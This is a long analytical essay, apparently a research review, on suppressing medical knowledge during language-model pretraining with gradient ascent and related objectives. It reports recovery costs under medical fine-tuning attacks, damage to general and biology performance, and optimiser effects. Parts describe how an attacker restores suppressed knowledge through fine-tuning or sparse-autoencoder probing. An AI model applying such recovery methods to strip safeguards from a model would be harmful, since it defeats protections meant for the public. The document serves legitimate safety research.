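Studies of unlearning in finished models give some reason to expect that suppression during pretraining leaves some target knowledge behind. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into more interpretable components, to test whether forgotten information could be restored. It could be with most approximate unlearning methods, because the information persisted in the intermediate layers even when the outputs suggested that unlearning had succeeded. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) used toy models that compress a list of features into a smaller hidden vector and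 then reconstruct them. It trained the output stage to stop reporting one feature. In some of these models, restoring a single number, the bias on that feature's output, was enough to make the model detect the feature again.

The toy result doesn't carry over directly, because the researchers had frozen the part of the model that encodes the features. Glarou and Jaggi's suppression steps can change every weight from the start of pretraining, before the model has a finished encoding that they could hide. Pretraining on stray medical text could still produce such an encoding, and only examining the intermediate layers would show whether it did.

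Fine-tuning can also provide better evidence with carefully chosen training and test questions. PubMed articles teach both medicine and the style of PubMed articles, so a falling loss could mean that the model is recovering old knowledge or learning something new. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes a test that separates the two. Researchers fine-tune an unlearned model on some of the facts it was supposed to forget and test it on others that can't be inferred from them. If it improves on the second group, it must have had that knowledge already.

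The cleanest version of the test uses randomly generated names and birth years, because one person's birth year can't be inferred from another's. In a stress test, researchers taught a model such facts through one set of layers and then tried to remove them with gradient ascent on other layers. Retraining recovered the information. One could apply the test to a suppressed model by placing invented medical facts in documents that are certain to pass the filter, then checking whether fine-tuning on half of the facts restores the other half. Nobody seems to have done this yet.

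Glarou and Jaggi's attack recovers the knowledge in only one way, by training the model further on medical articles until its average loss falls far enough. They tuned this attack seriously, but they say they didn't test adversarial modifications exhaustively, so another attack may need fewer than 2.09 million tokens. Their results also come from one preprint and cover only medicine, which is common on the web and fairly easy for a classifier to identify. Knowledge that could help somebody build a weapon is rarer and harder to separate from legitimate science. It is unknown whether suppression would slow an attacker seeking that knowledge, or one working with a model much larger than a billion parameters.

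## What does it cost the rest of the model?

Suppression made the rest of the model somewhat worse at every size that Glarou and Jaggi tested. On ordinary web text, it raised the loss by at most 0.06 nats per token compared with filtering alone. Even a small increase like this can matter, because lowering the loss by a few hundredths of a nat can take a lot of training. The damage is usually larger on exam questions, especially in biology, although the biology damage shrinks as the models grow.

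### General text and general questions

How much suppression harms the rest of the model depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. A developer who would have trained on everything should compare the suppressed model with the unfiltered one. A developer who would have filtered out the medical text anyway should compare it with the filtered model, which isolates the effect of the ascent steps. Suppression looks worse in the second comparison because filtering alone slightly improves the general loss.

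The figures below are in nats above the unfiltered model, and the questions come from MMLU.

| Parameters | General loss: filtering | General loss: suppression | General questions: filtering | General questions: suppression | Biology questions: filtering | Biology questions: suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | −0.03 | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.49 | +1.01 |
| 224M | −0.02 | +0.03 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.30 | +0.73 |
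| 521M | −0.02 | +0.04 | +0.01 | +0.17 | +0.40 | +0.70 |
| 1,030M | −0.02 | +0.01 | +0.03 | +0.16 | +0.44 | +0.59 |

On general text, suppression adds 0.05, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.03 nats to the filtered model's loss, from the smallest size to the largest. An increase of 0.06 nats means the model typically gives the right token about 6 per cent less probability. The smaller increase at the largest size may not be due to size, because Glarou and Jaggi used a suppression strength of 3 there instead of 5. They did this to keep general performance comparable across sizes, and they didn't report a run of the largest model at 5.

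On general questions, which cover every MMLU subject except biology and the health-related ones, suppression adds 0.07, 0.05, 0.16 and 0.13 nats. The two larger models lost more than the two smaller ones, even though the largest has the best general loss. One possible reason is that much of a web page can be predicted from grammar alone, while predicting the answer to an exam question mostly requires knowing the content. An average over web text would then understate a loss of knowledge that the exam questions reveal.

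The question scores also vary between checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. The table averages four checkpoints from the last tenth of training. On general questions, the 521-million-parameter suppressed model averaged +0.17 over those four but was at +0.28 at the final checkpoint, where the filtered model was at +0.06. The gap between the two models is 0.16 nats using the average and 0.22 using the final checkpoint. With that much variation and one pretraining run per size, the apparent rise with model size could be partly noise.

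### Biology

Filtering alone makes a model noticeably worse at biology, probably because the loose cut-off removes a lot of biology along with the medicine. Suppression adds another 0.52, 0.43, 0.30 and 0.15 nats of loss, from the smallest model to the largest. Compared with the filtered model, suppression typically gives each token of the correct answer about 40 per cent less probability in the smallest model and about 14 per cent less in the largest. In the largest model, the filter accounts for three quarters of the biology damage.

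The milder setting may explain some of the last drop but not the earlier ones, because the three smaller models all used a strength of 5. Across those three, the loss that suppression added on biology fell from 0.52 to 0.30 nats, while the loss it added on medicine rose from 2.55 to 3.42. For every nat added to the biology loss, suppression added about 5 nats to the medical loss at 113 million parameters, 11 at 521 million and 19 in the largest model. Suppression seems to be much better at removing medical knowledge without removing biology in the larger models.

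The smallest model's results are worse on running text. Glarou and Jaggi also measured the loss on abstracts from bioRxiv, a repository of biology preprints. At 113 million parameters, suppression raised the bioRxiv loss over the unfiltered model's by 1.11 times as much as it raised the PubMed loss, so on this measure the method barely distinguished medicine from biology. Filtering alone was no more selective, with a ratio of 1.29. When they split bioRxiv by subject, the loss rose more in fields close to medicine, such as immunology and pharmacology, than in the rest of biology at every model size.

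The tests may miss some of the damage close to medicine. The general loss covers documents that passed the loose filter, and the medical loss on web text covers documents above the strict cut-off, so neither includes the 15 per cent of the corpus between the two cut-offs. Judging by the classifier's test results, roughly 70 per cent of those documents aren't medical. They presumably include much writing on subjects such as nutrition and animal physiology, where training against medicine would probably do the most harm. The exam questions have a similar gap, because the researchers left nutrition, human ageing and human sexuality out of all three groups.

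An average can hide severe damage to one field. In one variant, the ascent steps and ordinary steps shared their optimiser history. Its general loss was slightly better than the unfiltered model's, but its loss on biology abstracts was 25.6 nats worse.

### Turning up the strength

The developer can choose how much general ability to give up by changing the suppression strength c. Glarou and Jaggi measured this trade-off at the three smaller sizes, using four values of c at each, from about 2 up to a maximum between 5 and 6. Unlike in the main runs, suppression began 60 per cent of the way through pretraining and then took place every 20 steps.

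Raising c is worthwhile when c is small, because the attacker then needs considerably more medical fine-tuning and the general loss hardly changes. At higher values of c, the fine-tuning needed for recovery levels off while the general loss keeps rising, and eventually the developer gives up general ability for almost no extra resistance.

It isn't surprising that the cost speeds up. The optimiser largely fixes the size of an update, so doubling c roughly doubles the distance that each ascent step moves the weights. For a displacement d, the change in the retained loss is approximately

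g·d + ½ dᵀHd

where g is the gradient of the retained loss and H describes how sharply that loss curves around the current weights. Doubling d doubles the first term but quadruples the second. A small step may therefore do little harm that the following ordinary steps can't repair, while a step twice as long can do up to four times as much. This doesn't explain why the recovery cost stops rising. Perhaps the ascent steps have by then disrupted most of what is specific to medicine, and a stronger push mainly reaches features that other subjects use.

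The curve improves with model size. One setting from each curve, chosen to give about the same general loss, shows by how much:

| Parameters | Strength c | General loss above unfiltered | Recovery cost relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 3.8 | +0.03 | 3.67× |
| 224M | 3.8 | +0.04 | 6.78× |
| 521M | 3.0 | +0.04 | 16.01× |

With practically the same harm to the rest of the model, relative resistance is more than four times as high at 521 million parameters as at 113 million. The highest resistance achievable at any strength also rose with model size. These results are better evidence about scale than the main runs because they don't depend on choosing an equally good value of c for every model. But the comparison stops at 521 million parameters, so nobody has measured where the billion-parameter model's curve begins to flatten.

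The best suppression strength also varies with model size, so a developer would need trial runs to find it, and those use more compute. If suppression starts late, several trials can share the first stretch of pretraining, so the search takes less compute.

### How much slower is the learning?

A loss gap in nats is hard to judge because loss falls more and more slowly during training. A gap of 0.05 nats may take very little training to close near the start of a run, but a large share of the compute near the end. Researchers therefore often express the gap as training time. Rathi and Radford do this with their compute slowdown, and *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) does it with a "Compute Ratio" for models with removable parts. Both measures compare a finished model with an ordinary model partway through training.

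Glarou and Jaggi report the general cost only in nats, but a scaling law allows a rough conversion. The estimate that follows is not theirs. It uses the formula that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues fitted to their own language models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the work behind the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

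Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For a model of fixed size, only the last term changes with more training. At 521 million parameters and 10.4 billion tokens, that term is 0.643 nats. The suppressed model is 0.06 nats worse than the filtered one, which is equivalent to raising the last term to 0.703. An ordinary model would reach that value after (0.643/0.703)^(1/0.28), or 73 per cent, of the same training. On this estimate, the suppressed model needed about 1.4 times as much training to match a filtered one.

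The same calculation for all four sizes gives:

| Parameters | Training needed, compared with an unfiltered model | Training needed, compared with a filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| 113M | 1.1× | 1.2× |
| 224M | 1.1× | 1.2× |
| 521M | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| 1,030M | 1.1× | 1.2× |

A larger model needs more training to make up the same gap in nats, because it is further along a flattening loss curve. If the gap in general loss stayed at 0.03 nats in much larger models, closing it would therefore take a growing share of a much larger amount of training compute.

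These factors are only rough estimates. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to other text, and loss per token depends on the tokenizer. Glarou and Jaggi rounded their losses to the nearest hundredth, so the gap of 0.03 nats at the largest size could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.04. That alone moves the factor between about 1.1 and 1.3. With a single pretraining run at each size, chance could easily shift the gap by another hundredth.

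The conversion also assumes that suppression only delays the model and that more training would close the gap. More training might not close it, because the ascent steps continue throughout pretraining and could keep the general loss slightly higher than it would otherwise be. One could test this by stopping the ascent steps some time before pretraining ends and checking whether the gap closes, though the remaining ordinary steps might also partly reduce the resistance.

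In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) directly measured the slowdown from a different pretraining method, which confines the unwanted knowledge to a small part of the network and deletes that part after training. For a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the target, the paper reports a slowdown on general subjects of 6 per cent in one place and 5 per cent in another. In a simpler experiment, with a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, the finished model was about as good at English as a filtered model that had done 80 per cent of its training.

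Those percentages may not be comparable with the factors in the table, because looking up a loss on an unfinished run can make a slowdown seem smaller than it is. Many developers lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which tends to reduce the loss. A checkpoint from the middle of a run hasn't had that reduction, so it has a higher loss than a model whose whole schedule was planned for that amount of text. The scaling formula describes models that have completed their schedules, so it tends to give larger slowdowns for the same gap.

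### Extra computation and memory

With one ascent step for every 50 ordinary steps, suppression adds about 2 per cent to pretraining compute. Using an objective that also needs predictions from a second model of the same size, as some forms of distillation do, raises this to about 2.7 per cent.

The comparisons with filtering give both models the same number of ordinary steps and don't count suppression's extra work. This hardly matters, because by the same scaling formula, 2 per cent more text would have lowered the filtered models' loss by less than 0.01 nats.

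Memory use increases more, because Glarou and Jaggi keep separate optimiser histories. With AdamW, training normally stores four numbers for each parameter: the parameter itself, its gradient and two running averages of past gradients. A second history adds two more averages, an increase of 50 per cent. Muon keeps only one average for most of the weights, so a second history raises the total from three numbers to four, and the increase approaches 33 per cent in large models. At four bytes per number, the model with 1,030 million parameters would go from about 12.4 to 16.5 gigabytes with Muon. These figures leave out the activations that training also holds in memory, so the percentage increase in total memory would be smaller.

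Neither the compute used for the ascent steps nor the general ability that the model fails to gain looks like a prohibitive drawback. If the estimates of the slowdown are even roughly right, the lost ability is the larger of the two, because making up for a slowdown of 1.2 times would take about ten times as much additional compute as the ascent steps themselves.

### What small models can't show

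The tests provide very little information about reasoning. Task loss is a reasonable sign of knowledge when the question is factual. But if the question is a calculation whose answer is "12", a model of this size probably can't do the calculation, so its task loss mostly reflects whether it predicts a number and how common that number is. A method could damage early mathematical ability without changing the task loss much.

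It is also unclear how a suppressed model would respond to post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and work through problems. Korbak and colleagues found part of the damage from unlikelihood training only when they fine-tuned their models on language tasks, so damage from pretraining can carry over into later training. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned their models only on PubMed articles. Roland and colleagues, who trained models of up to 5 billion parameters with removable modules, also list instruction tuning as an open question.

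While catching up with the unfiltered model during fine-tuning on PubMed, the suppressed models got worse at general questions by 0.33, 0.29 and 0.43 nats at the three smaller sizes. The filtered models got worse by only 0.09 to 0.13 nats. A suppressed model might lose other abilities more easily during further training, which would be a problem for legitimate users. But the suppressed models had also trained on more medical text by then, which could account for the difference.

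Nobody has tested whether a suppressed model is also slow to learn biology. Its resistance to medical fine-tuning is deliberate, but if that resistance extends to neighbouring subjects, it will also hinder biologists who want to adapt the model. Scores before fine-tuning can't answer this question, because on medical text they poorly predicted how long recovery would take, and there is no obvious reason they would predict better for biology. Fine-tuning the filtered and suppressed models on bioRxiv abstracts and comparing how fast they improve would test this with little compute.

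### Is there a second study?

A limited search found no group besides Glarou and Jaggi that had applied gradient difference or maximum entropy while pretraining a language model from scratch. They tried maximum entropy in their smallest model. Lee and colleagues used both objectives, but on models that had already finished pretraining. Shilov and colleagues intervened from the first step, but they controlled which parameters learned from the unwanted text instead of training the model against it. Roland and colleagues did the same with added modules, and used maximum entropy only after training, as a comparison.

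The evidence on cost comes from one preprint. The Alignment Forum commenter who vaguely remembered unlearning disrupting the rest of the model was right that it does, but in these models the disruption was modest, except in biology at the smaller sizes. If a second group repeated even the 113-million-parameter comparison with several pretraining seeds, the results would show how much of a 0.05-nat gap is due to chance.

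## Which objective works better during pretraining?

Plain gradient ascent beat maximum entropy in the only comparison made during pretraining so far, in which Glarou and Jaggi tried seven suppression objectives on their smallest model. In finished models, maximum entropy often does better. Yuan and colleagues, for example, found that it produced as much forgetting as gradient difference with far less damage. There are good reasons why pretraining might favour ascent, but the direct evidence against maximum entropy comes from a single run.

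### Seven objectives on one small model

All the models had 113 million parameters and trained on the filtered corpus with AdamW, whereas the main runs used Muon. Suppression started after 5 per cent of pretraining, with one suppression step for every 50 ordinary ones. It applied only to tokens that a classifier marked as medical, about 73 per cent of the tokens in documents like those in the forget set.

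| Objective | What a suppression step does at a medical token | Strengths tried (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Makes the observed token less likely, without limit | 2, 2.5, 3, 4 |
| Truncated gradient ascent | Does the same, but stops once the token is less likely than under random guessing | 2, 3 |
| Uniform-target self-distillation | Moves the observed token towards the probability of a random guess and keeps the others in proportion | 2, 3 |
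| Maximum entropy | Moves all tokens towards equal probability | 2 |
| Local entropy | Pulls the 5,000 highest logits towards the average logit | 2 |
| Distillation towards an early checkpoint | Moves the prediction towards what the same model predicted after 5 per cent of pretraining | 2, 3 |
| Distillation towards a small model | Moves the prediction towards that of a 61-million-parameter model trained on the filtered corpus | 2, 3 |

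Despite its name, the local entropy loss that Glarou and Jaggi use reaches zero only when the prediction is uniform over the whole vocabulary, as maximum entropy does. Zhai and colleagues, who devised local entropy, choose the leading tokens once and keep them. Glarou and Jaggi choose the top 5,000 again at every step and pull their values towards the average over the whole vocabulary. The highest values in a list can equal its average only if all the values are equal.

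Glarou and Jaggi plotted general loss against recovery cost for each run, and gradient ascent gave the best trade-off. They report numbers for only two objectives. At a strength of 2, ascent raised the recovery cost to about 1.96 times that of filtering, with a general loss 0.07 nats above the unfiltered model's. Distillation towards the early checkpoint raised it to 1.42 times at practically the same general loss, so ascent added more than twice as much resistance over filtering.

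In absolute terms, both gains are small. The attacker needs between six and seven updates to bring the filtered model back to the unfiltered model's loss on medical text. Early-checkpoint distillation adds about three updates, and ascent adds about six.

The gap between 1.42 and 1.96 is probably not due to chance in fine-tuning. When Glarou and Jaggi applied ascent to whole documents with the same optimiser and strength, the recovery cost relative to filtering was 1.93 times with one fine-tuning seed and 2.00 times averaged over three. The order of the fine-tuning articles therefore seems to matter much less than the choice of objective. Pretraining the models again from different random weights could change the results more, but nobody has tried that.

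As a partial check, Glarou and Jaggi tested the best-performing objectives, ascent and early-checkpoint distillation, at 224 million parameters, using only a strength of 4 for each. The advantage of ascent "appears to persist" at that size. They did not test maximum entropy above 113 million parameters.

### What happened with an untrained teacher

Glarou and Jaggi compared three earlier versions of the model as teachers for distillation: the untrained model with its random initial weights, the checkpoint at 5 per cent of pretraining, and a rolling teacher. They replaced the rolling teacher after every suppression step with the model that step produced.

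| Teacher | General loss above the filtered model | Recovery cost relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | +0.08 | 1.04× |
| Checkpoint at 5% | +0.09 | 1.42× |
| Rolling | +0.10 | 1.45× |

The untrained teacher matters most for judging maximum entropy. Its predictions are nearly uniform, so distilling towards it should be close to maximum entropy. Yuan and colleagues use a uniform target because an untrained model predicts this way, and Vasilev, Herold and colleagues (2025), in *Unilogit*, give a similar reason for setting the observed token's target probability to that of a random guess. Distilling towards the untrained model did nearly as much general damage as distilling towards the early checkpoint, but the extra resistance equalled about a quarter of one fine-tuning update.

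Glarou and Jaggi prefer the early checkpoint because it has learned little beyond the frequencies of words and short phrases. Given a sentence about heparin to continue, it predicts generic English. Ordinary pretraining also teaches generic English, so the unlearning steps and the ordinary steps don't work against each other on this point. A uniform target trains the model away from generic English too, and the next 50 ordinary steps restore it.

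A small calculation shows how much of the effort goes astray. Suppose a model that has learned English but very little pharmacology reads "The antidote to a heparin overdose is". It gives "a" a probability of 0.3, "the" 0.2 and "protamine" 0.02, and it spreads the rest evenly over 4,800 other words. The gradients on the logits, where a positive number means the step pushes the word down, are:

| Word | Maximum entropy | Gradient ascent, if the next word is "protamine" |
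|---|---|---|
| "a" | +1.19 | −0.30 |
| "the" | +0.71 | −0.20 |
| "protamine" | +0.03 | +0.98 |

Maximum entropy pushes "a" down 47 times as hard as "protamine". It never uses the word that comes next, so the medical article supplies only the context, not the fact. If the model doesn't yet know the fact, maximum entropy mostly flattens its predictions of ordinary English.

The teacher experiment is an imperfect proxy for maximum entropy. The list of settings labels these runs "top 1,024 tokens", which presumably means that the loss compared only 1,024 tokens of the vocabulary at each position. Glarou and Jaggi don't say how they chose them. If they took the teacher's most probable tokens, an untrained teacher would give an almost random selection, and the loss would miss most of the words the model was predicting. The runs also used only one strength and one fine-tuning seed. So the figure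 of 1.04 is some evidence that near-uniform targets do little during pretraining, but it isn't a measurement of maximum entropy.

The other two teachers were almost equally good. The rolling teacher keeps up with the model's general abilities, but any medical knowledge that survives one suppression step passes into the next teacher. Glarou and Jaggi expect this to be a bigger problem when the filter is weaker.

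They also used a small filtered model as a teacher. The teacher has more than half as many parameters as the student and was trained on the same kind of text, so it probably predicts medical articles almost as well as the student does. That would leave the suppression steps little to change.

### Why ascent might suit pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi's explanation is that ascent opposes medical predictions without prescribing a replacement, whereas more prescriptive objectives add assumptions that don't help.

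The gradients support part of this. When "a" is the next word in a medical article, ascent pushes "a" down, so it can harm grammar more than the table above suggests. But over many similar contexts, the average downward push on a word equals how often the word occurs minus the probability the model gives it. A word the model already predicts at the right rate gets no net push. Ascent therefore starts by pushing down words that medical text uses more often than the model predicts, which is the opposite of what the model would have learned next from the article. In a filtered model, those words should mostly be medical terms.

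This balance doesn't last by itself, because once a step has lowered the probability of "a" below its true rate, the next ascent step lowers it further. During pretraining, the ordinary steps between ascent steps restore the balance.

The idea that prescribing a replacement is harmful doesn't explain all the results, however. Uniform-target self-distillation appears to prescribe a complete distribution, but working out its gradient shows that, while the observed token is more likely than under random guessing, it points in exactly the same direction as the ascent gradient. Truncated ascent also follows that direction until it stops at the same level. Above that level, the three objectives differ only in how hard they push. Below it, uniform-target self-distillation reverses and raises the token's probability, though only very weakly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the downward push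 on the observed token's logit is:

| Probability of the observed token | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.000005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.30 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Truncated gradient ascent | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Uniform-target self-distillation | 2.60 | 0.15 | −0.000003 |

AdamW largely cancels the overall size of an objective's gradient, so the useful comparison is within each row. Most of the gradient from uniform-target self-distillation comes from tokens the model predicts well, which in medical text are mainly ordinary words, while most of the gradient from ascent comes from tokens the model predicts badly.

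If ascent's lead over these two objectives is more than noise, the lack of a floor seems to be an advantage during pretraining. A filtered model that has hardly ever seen "protamine" may already assign it a lower probability than random guessing would. Truncated ascent would then have no effect on the word, while plain ascent would keep lowering its probability. The lack of a floor may also be why medical loss reaches or exceeds the level of random guessing in the main experiments' largest models. The increase was much smaller in the 113-million-parameter AdamW model, where ascent on whole documents raised PubMed loss by only 0.75 nats. A floor would therefore have affected individual rare words far more than the average loss.

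Glarou and Jaggi didn't test unlikelihood loss, but by the same reasoning it should do worse than ascent, since its push also fades as the token becomes unlikely.

Maximum entropy has almost no gradient at the very first step, but this explains less of the result than one might expect, because the comparison began 5 per cent of the way through training, when the model's predictions were no longer uniform. The weak gradient might matter more in runs that suppress from the first step, where the optimiser would at first scale up a gradient with hardly any useful direction.

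None of this fully explains the benefit of ascent, because the same objective added only about 5 per cent to the effort needed to recover the unwanted knowledge when Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a finished model. A good ascent direction seems to help only when the model keeps learning between ascent steps.

### Why a separate retained loss added nothing

Glarou and Jaggi tested a separate retained loss with the early-checkpoint objective. It penalised any change in the model's predictions on general documents from those made just before suppression. At the first suppression step the model hasn't changed yet, so the penalty and its gradient are both zero. The penalty can act only from the second step, so they had to take two steps in a row to test it.

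| Suppression steps in a row | Retained loss | General loss above the filtered model | Recovery cost relative to filtering | Compute, in ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | +0.09 | 1.42× | 1 |
| 2 | No | +0.13 | 1.51× | 2 |
| 2 | Yes | +0.09 | 1.43× | 3⅓ |

Compared with two unprotected steps, the retained loss lowered the general loss from +0.13 to +0.09. But it also removed nearly all the resistance that the second step had added, so the developer runs the equivalent of 3⅓ steps to get the result of one.

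The ordinary training steps already protect retained knowledge, and they would happen anyway. But alternating them with suppression steps doesn't guarantee safety. *UNO* (2025) alternated ascent on the forget set with descent on retained data in finished generative models and still found catastrophic forgetting. Glarou and Jaggi's ratio of one suppression step to 50 ordinary ones probably matters, as does the fact that their model was still learning quickly. Their test of the retained loss doesn't show what would happen with more frequent suppression or with ascent as the objective.

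Ascent is sometimes competitive in finished models too. Vasilev and colleagues tested several methods for making Llama 3.1 8B forget famous people, with no retained data available. Ascent came close to their own method, and they suggest that it could be a viable alternative when it hasn't yet caused excessive forgetting. During pretraining, the ordinary training steps may keep ascent from reaching that point.

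### How strong is the case against maximum entropy?

For now, gradient ascent is a better choice than maximum entropy for pretraining. Maximum entropy did worse in the one direct test, the untrained teacher did badly, and the gradients plausibly explain both results. But the evidence shows only that maximum entropy is probably worse at this size and with these settings.

Maximum entropy ran at only one strength, while ascent ran at four. A single point can still lie clearly below another objective's curve, but a gentler or stronger setting of maximum entropy might have done better. The comparison also measured only general loss and recovery cost, so it wouldn't show whether maximum entropy does less damage to biology, for instance. The result at 113 million parameters is also weak evidence about larger models, since the benefit of ascent over filtering grew several times larger in the bigger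 models of the main experiments.

There are also better versions of maximum entropy to try. *BLADE* (2026) argues that the usual form keeps adjusting tokens whose predictions are already nearly uniform, which needlessly disturbs features that other subjects share. It instead stops training on a token once the prediction's entropy reaches a chosen fraction of the maximum. This could matter more during pretraining with separate optimiser histories, because the optimiser can turn a tiny leftover gradient into a large step.

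Patil, Malviya and colleagues (2026), in *CoPeP*, used related objectives while continuing to pretrain a 120-million-parameter protein model on successive yearly releases of a protein database. They treated sequences that curators later removed as examples of what a protein is not, and tried both gradient ascent and training on random labels. If the labels are uniformly random, training on them has the same average gradient as one form of maximum entropy. But they wanted a better protein model, so their benchmark measures how well the model understands proteins, not how quickly it relearns what it was trained against.

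A fair test would train with each objective at four or more strengths and compare the resulting curves at equal general loss, while also reporting biology loss. It would repeat the pretraining with several seeds, use both Muon and AdamW, and vary when suppression starts, since starting from the first step particularly disadvantages maximum entropy. It would also apply the objectives to whole documents as well as to selected tokens, and include unlikelihood loss. NPO would be harder to include because, as *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) explains, it suppresses unwanted text less strongly once that text has become much less likely than under the original model, and during pretraining there is no original model that knows medicine. Each run at 113 million parameters takes about 2.3 billion tokens and fits on a single GPU, so a university group could run most of these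 experiments.

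## Which training choices make the damage larger or smaller?

How a developer runs the suppression steps can matter more than which objective they choose. Glarou and Jaggi found that letting ascent steps and ordinary steps share one optimiser history did the most damage of the choices they tested. It ruined their models' predictions on biology abstracts but hardly changed the loss on ordinary web text. They also varied when suppression starts, whether they filter the corpus, and whether ascent applies to whole documents or only to medical words, but these choices had milder effects.

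### What the optimiser stores

The first of AdamW's two running averages, called the first moment or momentum, averages recent gradients, and the second moment averages their squares. If g is the current gradient, the averages change as follows:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Apart from some small corrections, the parameter then moves by −ηm/√v. Momentum smooths out noise between batches, and dividing by √v evens out the step sizes. For most weight matrices, Muon instead makes all the independent directions in the momentum equally large.

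If ascent steps and ordinary steps update the same running averages, m and v, an ascent gradient also affects the ordinary steps that follow it. It remains in m, so those steps still move partly in the direction that raises the loss on medical text. Its square remains in v, so those steps are smaller for parameters where the ascent gradient was large.

Glarou and Jaggi compared shared and separate histories in three pairs of models, where suppression started after 5 per cent of pretraining. The losses below are in nats above the unfiltered model's loss. "Biology" means bioRxiv abstracts outside the subjects closest to medicine.

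| Model | History | General loss | Biology loss | PubMed loss | Recovery cost relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113M, Muon | Separate | −0.02 | +0.57 | +0.47 | 1.66× |
| 113M, Muon | Shared | −0.01 | +25.60 | +10.99 | 1.62× |
| 113M, AdamW | Separate | +0.07 | +0.75 | +0.75 | 1.93× |
| 113M, AdamW | Shared | +0.05 | +14.13 | +13.83 | 1.79× |
| 224M, AdamW | Separate | +0.09 | +2.02 | +8.11 | 3.35× |
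| 224M, AdamW | Shared | +0.09 | +54.10 | +25.23 | 2.47× |

With an extra 25.6 nats of loss, the model typically gives the right token less than a hundred-billionth of the probability that the unfiltered model gives it. This extra loss does not benefit the developer, because recovery with a shared history took slightly less fine-tuning at 113 million parameters and considerably less at 224 million. Nearly all of the extra medical loss disappeared within the first few fine-tuning steps.

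The comparison is less clean for the 224-million-parameter pair, which used a suppression strength of 4 with the shared history and 3 with separate ones, while both 113-million-parameter pairs used 2 throughout. The stronger setting may account for some of the larger model's extra biology loss, but not for its faster recovery, since stronger suppression normally slows recovery. Each model was pretrained only once, but gaps this large in all three pairs are unlikely to be due to chance.

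### Why web text escapes the damage

A calculation with invented numbers suggests why biology suffers so much more than general text. Take a parameter that mainly serves medicine and biology. The filter removes much of the text that uses it, so its ordinary gradients are small, say 0.01, while each ascent gradient is 1 and points the other way. Let β₁ be 0.9 and β₂ be 0.95, which are common settings for language models, with one ascent step at strength 2 for every 50 ordinary steps. Over one such cycle, measured in full-sized ordinary steps, the parameter moves by roughly:

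| History | Push from the ascent gradient | Pull back from ordinary gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 2 | 50 |
| Shared | 6 | 4.5 |

When AdamW keeps separate gradient histories for the ascent and ordinary steps, it scales the small ordinary gradients up to full-sized steps, which can easily repair the damage. With a shared history, the ascent gradient stays in m, the running average of gradients, and moves the parameter mostly during the ordinary steps. Its large square also stays in v, the running average of squared gradients, and shrinks the repair to less than a tenth, so the parameter drifts further in the ascent direction with every cycle.

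If general text also used the parameter heavily, its ordinary gradients might be 1 instead of 0.01. The shared history would then produce a push of about 1 and a pull back of about 50, and general loss would hardly change. Real gradients are much noisier, but the calculation gives the same pattern as the experiments.

Muon keeps no second moment for its weight matrices, but it makes the directions in each update equally large, which can have a similar effect. If Muon keeps 95 per cent of its momentum at each step, an ascent gradient of 1 outweighs opposing gradients of 0.01 for about 30 of the next 50 steps. During that time, Muon can take full-sized steps in the ascent direction.

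Separating only the momentum isn't enough. When Glarou and Jaggi used AdamW at 113 million parameters with separate momentum but a shared second moment, general performance deteriorated severely. In the example, the ascent momentum would build up to its full value of 1, but √v would be only about 0.23 because most of the gradients in the shared average are small, so the ascent step would be more than four times its intended size.

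Other work also suggests that the optimiser can cause interference. *MAdam* (2026) gives a synthetic two-task example in which Adam's rescaling raises a loss that the combined update should have lowered. *DualOptim* (Zhong, Luo and Liu, 2025), which studies unlearning in image classifiers, reports much larger and more variable gradients on the forget set than on the retained data. Using separate optimisers reduced the average standard deviation of one method's results across forget sets from 2.33 to 0.66 percentage points.

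### Starting late

Glarou and Jaggi also started suppression at three different points in pretraining. They shortened the interval between ascent steps for the later starts, so models of the same size took the same number of them. They also lowered the strength to keep the general losses within about 0.01 nats of each other.

| Parameters | Start | Strength c | General questions | Biology questions | Recovery cost relative to filtering |
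|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 0% | 5 | +0.10 | +1.01 | 3.05× |
| 113M | 20% | 4.5 | +0.09 | +0.90 | 3.01× |
| 113M | 60% | 3.8 | +0.07 | +1.18 | 3.67× |
| 224M | 0% | 5 | −0.05 | +0.73 | 4.07× |
| 224M | 20% | 4.2 | −0.08 | +0.72 | 6.11× |
| 224M | 60% | 3.8 | +0.03 | +0.96 | 6.78× |
| 521M | 0% | 5 | +0.17 | +0.70 | 13.53× |
| 521M | 60% | 3.0 | +0.22 | +1.02 | 16.01× |

Starting unlearning 60 per cent of the way through training gave the highest recovery cost at every model size, but it also did the most damage to performance on biology. At 521 million parameters, starting immediately gave 85 per cent of the late start's recovery cost, with 0.32 nats less damage on biology and slightly less on general questions.

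Glarou and Jaggi conclude that early suppression becomes more attractive as models grow. The early start's advantage in biology scores supports this, growing from 0.17 to 0.23 to 0.32 nats, but the recovery costs show no steady trend. The early start's recovery cost is 83 per cent of the late start's at 113 million parameters, 60 per cent at 224 million and 85 per cent at 521 million. At 224 million, the best compromise seems to be a start at 20 per cent, which has 90 per cent of the late start's recovery cost and does the least damage to biology. Glarou and Jaggi didn't report that setting for the 521-million-parameter model.

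More frequent ascent steps don't explain the late start's advantage. Glarou and Jaggi trained another 113-million-parameter model with a weaker ascent step every 20 steps from the beginning. It took two and a half times as many ascent steps as the late-start model and had about the same general loss, but its recovery cost was only 2.77 times that of filtering.

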